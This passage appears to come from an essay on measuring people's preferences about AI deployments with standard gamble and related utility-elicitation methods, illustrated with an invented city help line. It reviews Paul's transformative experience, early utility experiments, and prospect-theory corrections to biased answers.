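It is much harder to tell whether using AI changes what people think of it. Brauner and colleagues cite several studies in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, and a meta-analysis that linked familiarity to lower perceived risk. Familiarity may increase trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Usage figures have a similar weakness. The 93% of callers in Riverside who chose a human over the city's AI may include both people who had tried the AI and disliked it and people who had never tried it.

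A staggered launch would give better evidence. A city could open its AI line in randomly chosen districts first, and ask residents of every district to choose between the same gambles before the launch and again six months later. Any difference between how answers changed in the early districts and how they changed in the others would be an effect of the launch, not of who chose to use the line. The answers from before the launch would also show whether the people who went on to use the line most already liked the idea.

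### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks some experiences have no adequate substitute. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you can't understand its value until you are one. Her real-life example is having a first child.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it is not rational to choose either to have a child or to remain childless by comparing what those future lives would be like. She calls having a child epistemically transformative because only the experience itself can teach a person what it is like, just as a description can't convey the colour of the sky to someone who has never seen colour. She also calls it personally transformative because it changes what the person cares about at a basic level.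 Someone comparing her possible future lives therefore can't assign a value to the one with a child, and she doesn't know what her tastes would be in that life.

If Ana can't know what an outcome would be like for her, that is a worse problem for a standard gamble than ordinary uncertainty. The interviewer can tell her how often the AI will fail, but no fact of that kind will tell her what the outcome would be like, so any indifference probability she gives is a guess about her own utility.

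The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports that critics have mostly attacked the claim about knowledge. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy likewise suggests that people can draw on similar types of experience. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parenthood predictably brings lost sleep and less money, which many people have already experienced. Amy Kind thinks that people with good imaginations can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames our failures to foresee what an experience will be like on poor imagination and on our refusal to believe what others tell us.

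Paul replies to Harman that a person with enough similar experience may already have gone through the transformation, so parenthood would not be transformative for her. This saves the definition, but it makes whether an experience is transformative depend on the person's history. That is useful for survey designers, because it means they should ask what each respondent has already been through rather than whether an outcome is transformative in general.

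Others reply that testimony can be enough for a rational choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this view to Paul Bloom and to Tom Dougherty and colleagues. Sarah Moss's work suggests a limit. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't assume that her own chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50%. Similarly, a caller with a stammer can't rely on a report that 80% of callers are satisfied with an AI line unless she knows the figure holds for callers who stammer.

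Most AI deployments are not transformative in Paul's sense. She allows that people can try a new food and move on if they don't like it, and a first ride in a driverless taxi seems similar. Growing up with an AI companion might be transformative, since it could shape what a person wants from friendship. Someone who grew up with one might value human company less than she otherwise would have, and asking her afterwards would not tell us whether the change was good for her.

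The problem of changing values therefore remains even if the critics are right about knowledge. Richard Pettigrew proposes that the choice should serve both a person's present and future selves. Harsanyi avoids the problem of changing desires by counting only a person's present preferences, whether informed or actual. But a city planning a three-year deployment still has to decide whether "present" means before or after the launch. It should at least collect answers at both times, and explain why if it averages them.

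### The costs of insisting on experience

Even if experience improves answers, interviewing only people who have used a new deployment will mostly reach early adopters, who may like new technology, have time to learn it, or have easy problems that an AI can solve. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited its respondents online, and 67% of them were under 35. A high rate of AI use among them does not show that older people, or people with poor internet access, would have similar experiences.

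People may also adapt to conditions that they should not have to put up with. Peeters argues that a patient's adapted values are not a measurement error, because quality of life depends on how the patient sees it. Some quality-of-life researchers disagree and try to correct for such changes. Peeters's argument is convincing for someone who has found other things to enjoy, but less so for a caller who rates W as tolerable because she no longer expects the city to help her. A designer can't distinguish these two cases from the ratings alone, and so should also ask what happened to the problems that people called about. We also can't assume that everyone adapts. Peeters cites large panel studies from Germany and Britain in which people with a major disability were no more satisfied with life seven years after its onset than in the first year.

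The most serious drawback is that the sample may leave out people the system harms. Suppose 100 people used the help line before it switched to AI alone, and 20 of them have since given up calling. Of the 80 who still call, 36 would refuse to keep the system, as would 18 of the 20 who left. A survey of current callers would find 45% against the system, while a survey of all 100 original callers would find 54%. In the colostomy study, death or declining health was one of the most common reasons for dropping out, so the patients who remained were healthier than colostomy patients usually are.

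Riis and colleagues checked for this. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to take part, so they gave a one-question mood survey to 126 of those who had declined. Those patients averaged 0.74, close to the 0.70 average of the patients in the study. A city could do the same by finding former callers through old call records, complaints and the walk-in office, and asking them one short question about why they stopped calling. Their answers would show whether they had solved their problems elsewhere or still had them.

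## Ways to ask the questions

In every kind of gamble question, the interviewer holds all but one part of the choice fixed and varies that part until the respondent finds the two options equally good. The formats differ mainly in which part varies. On the invented help line, four of them might look like this:

| Format | First option | Second option | What the interviewer varies |
|---|---|---|---|
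| Standard gamble | M for certain | B with probability p, otherwise W | p |
| Certainty equivalent | A wait of x minutes for certain | An equal chance of a 25-minute or a 60-minute wait | x |
| Two gambles | M with probability 0.50, otherwise W | B with probability r, otherwise W | r |
| Trade-off | 60 minutes if the city wins a grant, 75 if it doesn't | x minutes if the city wins the grant, 90 if it doesn't | x |

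### The standard gamble

With W at 0 and B at 1, Ana's indifference probability is her utility for M. Few people can produce such a number from nowhere, so an interviewer usually works towards it through a series of choices. The fastest series halves the remaining interval each time:

| Choice | Chance of B in the gamble | Ana takes | Her indifference probability lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | M | 0.50 and 1 |
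| 2 | 75% | M | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 88% | The gamble | 0.75 and 0.88 |
| 4 | 81% | The gamble | 0.75 and 0.81 |
| 5 | 78% | M | 0.78 and 0.81 |

Five choices leave an interval about 0.03 wide, because halving 1 five times gives 1/32. Even an interval this narrow leaves the relative sizes of the steps uncertain. At 0.78 the step from W to M is 3.5 times the step from M to B, and at 0.81 it is 4.3 times. A sixth choice would halve the interval again, but Ana may not be able to tell a 79% chance from an 80% one.

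Halving also never returns to an interval it has ruled out. If Ana misreads the second choice and takes the gamble at 75%, every later offer will be below 75%. She will pick M each time, and the analyst will estimate her value for M at about 0.73. When every answer after a given choice is the opposite of the answer to that choice, the interviewer should repeat that choice.

The standard gamble is demanding because respondents have to understand numerical probabilities and take them at face value. It is also very convenient because, as Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, only the probability has to vary in fine steps. The outcomes can be as different from one another as B, M and W, so this is the obvious format for comparing whole arrangements.

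### The certainty equivalent

Here the interviewer fixes the gamble and varies the certain outcome. If a respondent finds c for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives x with probability p and z otherwise, then

u(c) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(z).

Suppose Ana finds a certain wait of 40 minutes as good as an equal chance of waiting 25 or 60 minutes. If 60 minutes has a utility of 0 and 25 minutes has a utility of 1, then 40 minutes has a utility of 0.5. The interviewer can then split each half of the utility scale in the same way. The certain wait that Ana finds as good as an equal chance of 40 or 60 minutes has a utility of 0.25, and the one she finds as good as an equal chance of 25 or 40 minutes has a utility of 0.75.

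Every question in this series uses an even chance, which most people grasp more easily than an 88% chance. People are also more used to judging amounts than probabilities. But the outcome must be a quantity, such as a waiting time, a price or the share of calls that an AI gets wrong. Ana can't name an arrangement a little better than M the way she can name a wait a little shorter than 40 minutes.

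Some respondents also answer by calculating the gamble's average, as 20 of 81 participants did in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments. A caller who did this would answer 42.5 minutes, and it would be hard to tell whether she valued every minute equally or had just done the arithmetic.

### Two gambles and no certain option

The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent both compare a certain outcome with a risky one, and many people treat certainty as special. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility described choices well when no outcome was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of their participants.

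*Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) avoids the problem by replacing the certain outcome with a second gamble. Ana compares a chance q of M with a chance r of B, and gets W if she loses either gamble. W has a utility of 0, so at the point of indifference

q × u(M) = r × u(B), and therefore u(M) = r / q.

If the interviewer sets q at 0.50 and Ana is indifferent when r is 0.40, then u(M) is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. This matches her answer to the standard gamble, as it should if her choices fit expected utility.

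Every question uses the same worst outcome and none depends on an earlier answer, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next. Ana also gambles whichever option she picks, so any dread or thrill should affect both sides about equally. But she has to keep two probabilities in mind, and dividing by q magnifies her errors. If she says 0.42 when she means 0.40, her utility for M comes out at 0.84 instead of 0.80. The calculation also still uses the stated probabilities, so misperceiving them does some harm, though less than it otherwise would. For outcomes like B, M and W, this format seems the best alternative when a designer suspects that certainty is swaying people.

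### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's own method removes the probabilities from the calculation altogether. It needs an uncertain event, and the respondent doesn't have to know how likely the event is. Suppose that next year's waits on the help line depend on whether the city wins a state grant. Ana compares two plans:

- Plan 1: 60 minutes with the grant, 75 minutes without it.
- Plan 2: x minutes with the grant, 90 minutes without it.

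Plan 2 has a 15-minute longer wait if the grant fails, so it must offer a shorter wait if the grant comes through. Ana is indifferent when x is 40. The interviewer then puts her answer into Plan 1, which now offers 40 minutes with the grant and 75 without it, and asks again. This time she is indifferent when x is 25.

Let p be the probability that Ana gives to the grant. Her first answer means that

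p × u(60) + (1 − p) × u(75) = p × u(40) + (1 − p) × u(90),

which rearranges to

p × [u(40) − u(60)] = (1 − p) × [u(75) − u(90)].

Her second answer gives, in the same way,

p × [u(25) − u(40)] = (1 − p) × [u(75) − u(90)].

The right-hand sides are identical. The left-hand sides must therefore be equal too, and dividing both by p leaves

u(40) − u(60) = u(25) − u(40).

Ana values cutting the wait from 60 minutes to 40 exactly as much as cutting it from 40 to 25, because each cut just makes up for having to wait 90 minutes instead of 75 if the grant fails.

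Suppose that Ana distorts probabilities. She gives the grant a weight w and its failure a weight v, which needn't match the true odds or even add up to 1. Replacing p and 1 − p with w and v doesn't change the result, because w cancels just as p did, as long as it is above zero and the same in both questions. The interviewer could even say that the city will "probably" win the grant, without knowing what probability Ana takes that to mean.

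The waits must meet two restrictions. In some theories of choice, the weight a person gives an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse result. The grant must therefore bring the shorter wait in every plan, which is why 75 and 90 are both longer than 60. People may also weigh losses differently from gains. A caller used to waiting 50 minutes might see 60 minutes as a loss and 40 as a gain, so the designer should give her waits that are all longer or all shorter than 50.

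The interviewer can then ask which wait is as much better than 25 minutes, in utility, as 25 is than 40. If the interviewer keeps repeating this step, eventually no wait will be short enough. Wakker and Deneffe had this problem when they asked 54 students and young doctors to imagine choosing between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. The number of years they would live depended on the disease and the operation. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so the last step of 8.4 years was worth as much as the first step of 5.3. Wakker and Deneffe had to leave out four participants because no length of life would have made them indifferent between the operations in the last question.

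The trade-off method is laborious because it takes two answers to place the 40-minute wait halfway between 60 and 25, while the certainty equivalent takes one. Some people also take a shortcut by keeping all their steps the same size, as 16 of the 81 participants did. The method suits outcomes that come in degrees, and respondents who are uneasy with numerical probabilities or don't believe the ones they are given. Such disbelief may be common with AI, because nobody can give a trustworthy figure for the chance that a new system will work. Where the probabilities are reliable, a simpler fix may be enough. *Equal Tails* reports that modified certainty-equivalent and two-gamble questions agreed with the trade-off method once all the gambles being compared covered the same range of outcomes.

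### Linking one gamble to another

A designer sometimes has to compare outcomes of very different importance. But a worst anchor as bad as a caller losing her home crowds people's answers together near 1. Linked gambles get around this by using an outcome valued in one gamble as an anchor in another:

1. Each respondent values M between W and B. Ana answers 0.80 and Ben 0.40.
2. Each then values W between losing a home and B. Both answer 0.95.
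3. The analyst puts losing a home at 0 and B at 1. W is then at 0.95, and M lies above it by the respondent's first answer times the remaining 0.05.

In symbols, if p is the answer to the first question,

u(M) = u(W) + [1 − u(W)] × p.

This gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99 for Ana and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.97 for Ben, and neither had to distinguish a 99% chance from a 97% chance. Health researchers use the same method. Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, had participants value six health states between the best and worst states that a questionnaire could describe, and then value the worst state between full health and death.

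The weakness of linked answers is that they all depend on the shared anchor. If Ana answers 0.96 instead of 0.95 in the second step, the gap between W and B shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04. Every difference between help-line arrangements then appears a fifth smaller relative to the loss of a home. The step from W to M is still 4 times the step from M to B, because both shrink by the same proportion. Linked answers can therefore be reliable for comparing help-line arrangements with each other but badly wrong about how much the help line matters compared with housing. Asking about more arrangements wouldn't help, because the same error would affect them all.

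In the trade-off method, each answer is used in the next question, so errors build up as the chain gets longer. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of their number, so Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the error in the ninth value will be about three times the error in the first. If the errors are all in the same direction, the error in the ninth value could be nine times the first. Health researchers have often found that linked standard gambles give higher values than direct ones, which suggests that the errors do go in one direction.

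The remedy is to keep chains short and check them. In the trade-off method, the interviewer can check a chain by repeating the questions with a different loss. If Ana would accept a rise from 80 to 96 minutes without the grant in exchange for a cut from 60 to 40 minutes with it, she should accept the same rise for a cut from 40 to 25.

### Searching for the point of indifference

Whatever the format, the interviewer has to find the chance of the better outcome at which the respondent is indifferent. One way is to offer a series of choices, like Ana's five. Health researchers often use a "ping-pong" version, which alternates between low and high chances (10%, 90%, 20%, 80%), closing in from both ends. Another way is a choice list, also called titration, which shows all the chances at once. The respondent ticks those at which she would gamble, crosses those at which she wouldn't, and marks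 where she finds it hardest to decide. The interviewer can also ask directly for the chance at which she is indifferent.

These procedures give different numbers, though in theory they should all give the same one. In *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998) randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that were identical except for the search. The volunteers valued two conditions caused by Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited illness, and titration gave values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. The difference remained when the volunteers repeated the questions two and three weeks into the study. A shift of this size would be serious for the help line. If Ana's answer rose from 0.80 to 0.90, her step from W to M would grow from 4 to 9 times her step from M to B.

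Brazier and Dolan found a similar gap among 58 staff and students at a British medical school. For the first four health states that people valued, the list gave values between 0.04 and 0.14 higher than ping-pong did, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. People refused any risk on 25 of 203 occasions with the list, and on 6 of 203 with ping-pong. One participant said that ping-pong "yo's, yo's you around", while the list makes you more cautious. This study is weaker evidence than Lenert's trial about the effect of the search itself, because here the ping-pong group also had an interviewer and a visual aid.

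Asking directly for a number is quicker. Wakker and Deneffe's participants wrote down the value at which their preference would switch, and finished all the questions in about 20 minutes. But 5 of the 54 in the experiment on length of life gave answers that implied they preferred fewer years to more, presumably because they had misunderstood. Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001), in *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview*, distinguish between simpler questions that only make answers noisier and those that also shift the average. Researchers can still use the first kind to study a population, since the noise will average out, but a larger sample won't correct a shift in the average.

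Using one search procedure throughout is probably safest for a survey about AI, because differences between groups of callers then can't come from the search. If resources allow, the designer should also use a different procedure for a random part of the sample. If the result for Ana's group is 0.80 with one procedure and 0.90 with the other, the city should know that before it relies on either figure.

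### Visual aids, practice and order

Brazier and Dolan's interviewer showed each chance on a board with a pie chart. Participants rated this version slightly easier to use and to understand than the list. Without being prompted, 16 said the board made things easier, although 4 found it confusing. Wakker and Deneffe switched from a grid to a branching diagram because people preferred the diagram.

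But an aid that people like may not give better data. In *Valuing health states*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues compared interviews that used boards with booklets that people filled in themselves. According to Brazier and Dolan, the booklets gave more consistent and reliable standard gamble values than the boards. Those boards differed in design from Brazier and Dolan's own. A designer should test an aid by asking some people the same question twice, with and without it.

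Practice questions should have an obvious answer. Brazier and Dolan began by offering full health with a probability of 1 against a worse health state for certain. The equivalent for Ana is B for certain against M for certain. If she picks M, she has either misread the question or ranked the arrangements differently from what the interviewer thought, and it is worth finding out which before going on. (For Cleo, who ranks M first, picking M would be the right answer.)

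The order of the questions also affects answers. In Brazier and Dolan's study, each participant switched procedures after four health states, and the gap between the procedures almost disappeared for the last three states. The most likely reason is that people remembered their earlier values and stayed close to them. Randomising the order spreads such effects evenly, and asking a few questions again later shows how consistent the answers are. The trade-off method limits randomisation because its questions depend on earlier answers. Wakker and Deneffe always had to ask their trade-off questions first, so order may account for some of the differences they found between formats.

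### Playing a gamble for real

Economists have long distrusted answers about choices that have no real consequences for the respondent. In 1942, Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman attacked an experiment by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in which people chose between imaginary goods. They wanted real reactions rather than "conjectural responses to hypothetical stimuli". According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, economists still typically insist on real payments, while psychologists generally think them unnecessary.

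Researchers often collect all the answers first, then draw one choice at random and carry out whatever the respondent picked. Paying out every choice would be expensive, and early wins or losses might change how people choose later. *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Suppes and Walsh, 1959) describes an early version of this method. Eight sailors made all their choices in a session, then drew ten numbers from an envelope and rolled a die for those ten bets.

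Because only one choice will be drawn to count, and it could be any of them, the respondent does best to answer each question as if it were the only one. (This assumes the independence axiom, because the whole survey is a gamble over its questions.) The questions should also be fixed in advance, as they are in a choice list. If each offer depends on the last answer, a respondent can choose M over a gamble they prefer to make the next gamble more attractive, and may benefit if that gamble is drawn.

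A city could do this on a small scale with the help line. It could promise each respondent one arrangement for a month, then draw one row from her completed list. Ana chose M over a 75% chance of B, so if that row is drawn, human staff take her calls for the month. She chose the gamble when the chance of B was 90%, so if that row is drawn, the city spins a wheel that gives her a 90% chance of a month of B and a 10% chance of a month of W. The city would have to run all three arrangements at once, with the same safeguards and limits as any other month-long trial.

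Researchers can carry out a gamble for real only if they can deliver the outcome to one person at a time, soon, and without serious or lasting harm. Most outcomes of deploying AI fail at least one of these conditions. A researcher can't give Ana a city where AI has replaced the call-centre staff and Ben one where it hasn't, and no ethics committee would let a study take away someone's job at random. Questions about the outcomes that matter most therefore have to be hypothetical, as they are in health research, where nobody carries out the 5% chance of death. Where a gamble can be carried out, researchers could ask one random group of callers about the month for real and another hypothetically. Comparing the two groups' answers would give at least a rough idea of how far to trust hypothetical answers about larger changes.

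### The first experiments

In 1951, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee published the first attempt to measure vNM utilities from real choices. According to Moscati, ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard received $1 at the start of each session and used it to bet on poker dice. A participant could refuse a bet and keep what he had. If he accepted, he either won a stated prize between 2.5 cents and $5.07 or lost 5 cents. The experimenters told him the odds and varied the prize, because they thought people understood money better than probabilities.

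People did not always answer the same offer in the same way, so Mosteller and Nogee counted a participant as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time. They set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. If p is the chance of winning, indifference then means that

p × u(prize) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0, and therefore u(prize) = (1 − p) / p.

If a participant was indifferent about taking a bet with a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize had a utility of 2 for him. The method produced a utility curve for everyone except one erratic student. The students tended to avoid risk and the guardsmen tended to seek it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets. They admitted that the predictions "are not so good as might be hoped", although the general direction was right.

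The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel thought they could improve on Mosteller and Nogee's experiment. They ran their own in 1954 and published it as a book, *Decision Making*, in 1957. Their earlier report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), sets out their objections. Mosteller and Nogee had assumed that people took the odds at face value. They had almost always asked people to choose between betting and not betting, so any taste for gambling would distort the results as much as possible. They also had not properly checked that the gaps between the utilities they measured meant anything.

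To deal with the odds, Davidson and colleagues looked for an event that each participant treated as equally likely to happen or not. A coin didn't work, because most people preferred either heads or tails. They settled on a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Someone who doesn't care whether he wins 13 cents on ZOJ and loses 7 on ZEJ, or the other way round, must think the two equally likely. This test works before anyone has measured his utilities. If he is then indifferent between a bet that pays x or y and another that pays v or z, the equal chances cancel and

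u(x) − u(v) = u(z) − u(y).

The participants were 19 male students who had signed up for stapling work at $1 an hour. They could instead gamble with their $2 of wages, and would have to staple for nothing if they lost it all early. (The experimenters had secretly promised the employment office that nobody would average less than $2 a session.) After the opening rounds, participants made all their choices before rolling for any of them. The experimenters set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1, and searched for the sums of money with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5.

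For one participant, a loss of 10 to 11 cents came out at −3. Going from a 4-cent loss to this larger loss mattered as much to him as going from a 4-cent loss to a 6-cent win. If he had valued every cent equally, a loss would have had to reach 14 cents to be as bad. Across all participants, only a third of the measured ranges included the figure expected if every cent mattered equally.

The answers of 15 of the 19 students passed all the consistency checks. Of the other four, two had not wanted to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and knew they were choosing erratically. When Davidson and colleagues measured some of the students again, days or weeks later, 42 of 48 ranges overlapped with the earlier ones. One early question did include a sure loss. Later questions depended on the answer, so they checked it against a choice between two bets and had to correct it for about a third of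 the students.

These results show that the method can work when the stakes are cents, the odds are even and the bets are simple. Several reviewers at the time, including Kenneth Arrow, doubted that it would extend much further. Suppes and Walsh later used each sailor's utility curve to predict his choices between new bets, and were right in 58% of the cases where the curve favoured one bet. Assuming that he would take the bet with the higher average payout did almost as well, at 57%.

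A 1955 experiment by Davidson and Suppes may be a better guide to AI deployments because its prizes were classical records instead of money. Seven music students chose between gambles for these records. Moscati reports that so many of their preferences were circular that it was hard even to rank the records for them, probably because the records seemed too much alike. B, M and W also differ in kind and have no prices to rank them by. If respondents can't tell two outcomes apart when ranking them, the designer should drop or redescribe one before offering any gambles.

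## Detecting and correcting distorted answers

Even a careful respondent who knows every outcome well can give a misleading indifference probability. People depart from expected utility in several regular ways, most of which push standard gamble answers upwards. The form of the question may therefore have considerably raised Ana's answer of 0.80 for human staff on the invented help line.

### The pull of certainty

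In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that no set of utilities can explain. The first is between these options:

- $1 million for certain
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The other choice is between these:

- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people take the certain million when they can have it, and the 10% chance of $5 million when they can't. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who prefers the certain million must then have

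u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), and therefore 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

But she prefers the 10% chance of $5 million, which means that 0.10 × u($5m) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m). Her choices violate the independence axiom, because the two problems differ only in an 89% chance, shared by both options, that pays $1 million in one problem and nothing in the other.

Professionals do this too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a version based on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. When one option was a certain $25,000, 68% chose it over a gamble with a top prize of $75,000. When the experimenters removed a $25,000 payment common to both options, 77% chose the gamble. These two choices are inconsistent, and 53% of the managers made both.

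In a standard gamble, if M appeals to Ana partly because it is certain, she will demand a higher chance of B before she gives up M. The analyst will then mistake the appeal of certainty for satisfaction with the human staff.

### Probability weighting

Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory describes how people actually choose, rather than how they should. To estimate its parameters, they asked 25 graduate students to choose between money gambles and certain amounts. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. We would expect this if people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller.

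Tversky and Kahneman described the pattern with a formula that turns a stated probability p into the weight that a person gives it. For gains the formula is

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61).

The function for losses, w⁻, is the same with 0.69 in place of 0.61. A person who fits the formula for gains treats an 80% chance as 61%, a 40% chance as 37% and a 10% chance as 19%. If M is really worth 0.61 to Ana, she will answer 0.80, because an 80% chance feels like 61% to her. The weight equals the stated probability somewhere between 0.30 and 0.40, and answers below that point are too low.

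### Loss aversion

The same students accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if they could win about $202. From all the students' choices, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median loss-aversion coefficient, λ, of 2.25, which means a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

In a standard gamble, M stays the same from one choice to the next while the chance of B changes. According to *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), people tend to take an outcome from the unchanging option as their reference point. If Ana does this with M, she sees B as a gain and W as a loss, even though nothing in the gamble is labelled as a loss. She then gives the fall to W more than twice the weight she would give an equal rise, so she asks for better odds.

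### Liking or disliking the gamble itself

Harsanyi wanted to keep process utility out of the measurement but had no way to find out how much of it an answer contained. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) provides a way. In its model, an outcome has one value when it is certain and another when it is a prize in a gamble, and the difference reflects how much the person dislikes gambling. An interviewer can measure the value inside gambles by asking people to choose between two gambles, with no certain option, and then compare it with the answer to a standard gamble. If Ana's two-gamble answer had put M at 0.70 and her standard gamble at 0.80, certainty itself would be worth 0.10 to her. For a caller who enjoys gambling, the difference would be negative, and the standard gamble would undervalue M.

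Even a small cost can matter. In a worked example, Diecidue and colleagues reproduce Allais's pattern by taking just 5% off the utility of every prize in a gamble. They also prove that a person with any such taste will sometimes choose an option that is plainly worse. If M is worth 0.80 to Ana when certain and 0.70 in a gamble, she will prefer M for certain to a gamble with a 90% chance of M and a 10% chance of B, because

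0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.73.

But the gamble can't leave her with anything worse than M. Gamblers make the opposite mistake when they bet the same amount on odd and on even at roulette. They can't make a profit, and they lose both stakes if the ball lands on zero.

Probability weighting, loss aversion and a dislike of gambling itself can each distort answers by making people prefer certainty. An analyst who adjusted for all three separately would probably correct the same error more than once.

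### Answers that contradict one another

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, give one of the pairs:

- a 97% chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1
- a 31% chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50

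The two bets are each worth a little under $4 on average. People chose to play the safer bet, but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

These reversals persist even when money is at stake. Mellers and colleagues told 24 students that two gambles would be drawn from each rating or pricing task, and that they would play whichever one they had ranked higher. This gave the students a reason to rank the gambles the same way in every task, but their rankings still changed from task to task.

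If a survey asks some callers to choose between arrangements and others to name an equivalent waiting time, the two groups might therefore disagree because they were asked different questions. The standard gamble has a similar problem, because people answer it with a probability and so may focus on probabilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that we can't tell whether this raises or lowers the answer. Ana might focus on the chance of getting B or on the chance of ending up with W.

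Their own experiment shows how much the values from two gamble questions can differ. Over five sessions, 65 Spanish economics students valued the same two health states by five methods. One state involved moderate pain and some trouble with walking and washing. When the students imagined 24 years in it, the median standard gamble answer was 0.68. They also compared a 35% chance of those years with a smaller chance of 24 healthy years, and the median answer of 17% implies a value of 0.17 / 0.35 = 0.49. The model of Diecidue and colleagues, fitted to these data, implies that a health state counted for 1.26 to 1.66 times as much when it was certain as when it was uncertain.

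Linked standard gambles also disagree with direct ones, and Bleichrodt and colleagues cite four health studies from 1982 to 2003 in which standard gamble procedures that should have agreed did not. Loss aversion alone could explain why linked values tend to be higher. Take a caller for whom W is truly halfway between losing her home and B, and M is halfway between W and B. On a scale from losing her home to B, M is worth 0.75. If λ is 2.25 and she reads probabilities correctly, she will give 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69 in each linked question, and the analyst will calculate

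0.69 + 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.91.

If asked directly, she will give 0.87. Both values are too high, but the linked value is higher because her loss aversion affects it twice.

The standard gamble also gives higher values than the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life instead of taking a risk. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared the two methods in 97 Dutch students (a QALY is a year of life adjusted for its quality). For three fairly mild health states, the average values were 0.75, 0.71 and 0.52 with the standard gamble, and 0.67, 0.61 and 0.39 with the time trade-off. The two sets of values can't both be right, but the time trade-off values can't be assumed correct, since loss aversion inflates them too.

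### Deriving the correction

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to correct distorted answers. The method uses prospect theory to infer how much people value the outcomes from their answers, then applies expected utility to those values to make decisions.

Suppose that M is Ana's reference point, with W at 0 and B at 1 as before. The gamble offers her a gain of 1 − u(M) with probability p and a loss of u(M) with probability 1 − p. According to prospect theory, its value to her is

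u(M) + w⁺(p) × [1 − u(M)] − λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(M).

M for certain is worth u(M). At the point of indifference the two are equal, so the weighted gain must balance the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × [1 − u(M)] = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(M).

Solving for u(M) gives the correction:

u(M) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)].

If a respondent takes probabilities at face value and has a λ of 1, the right-hand side reduces to p, the ordinary standard gamble value.

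### Corrected values for the help line

For Ana's answer of 0.80, the 1992 weights are w⁺(0.80) = 0.607 and w⁻(0.20) = 0.257. With λ at 2.25,

u(M) = 0.607 / (0.607 + 2.25 × 0.257) = 0.51.

The table applies the same calculation to the other two callers. The weighting-only column assumes the respondent takes W as her reference point. Everything is then a gain, so λ has no effect and the value is w⁺(p). The last two columns show the size of the step from W to the middle outcome relative to the step from the middle outcome to the best one.

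| Respondent and middle outcome | Answer | Weighting alone | Weighting and loss aversion | Ratio of steps, raw | Ratio of steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, M | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| Ben, M | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Cleo, B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Ana's two steps are now about equal. Cleo's value hardly changes because her distortions cancel. She overweights the 10% chance of M, which lowers her answer, and her loss aversion raises it.

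The correction also reverses the advice about the contractor's offer, which gives a 0.5 chance of B, 0.3 of M and 0.2 of W. Ana's raw answer implies that she should refuse it. With the corrected value, the offer is worth 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.65 and M is worth 0.51, so she should accept.
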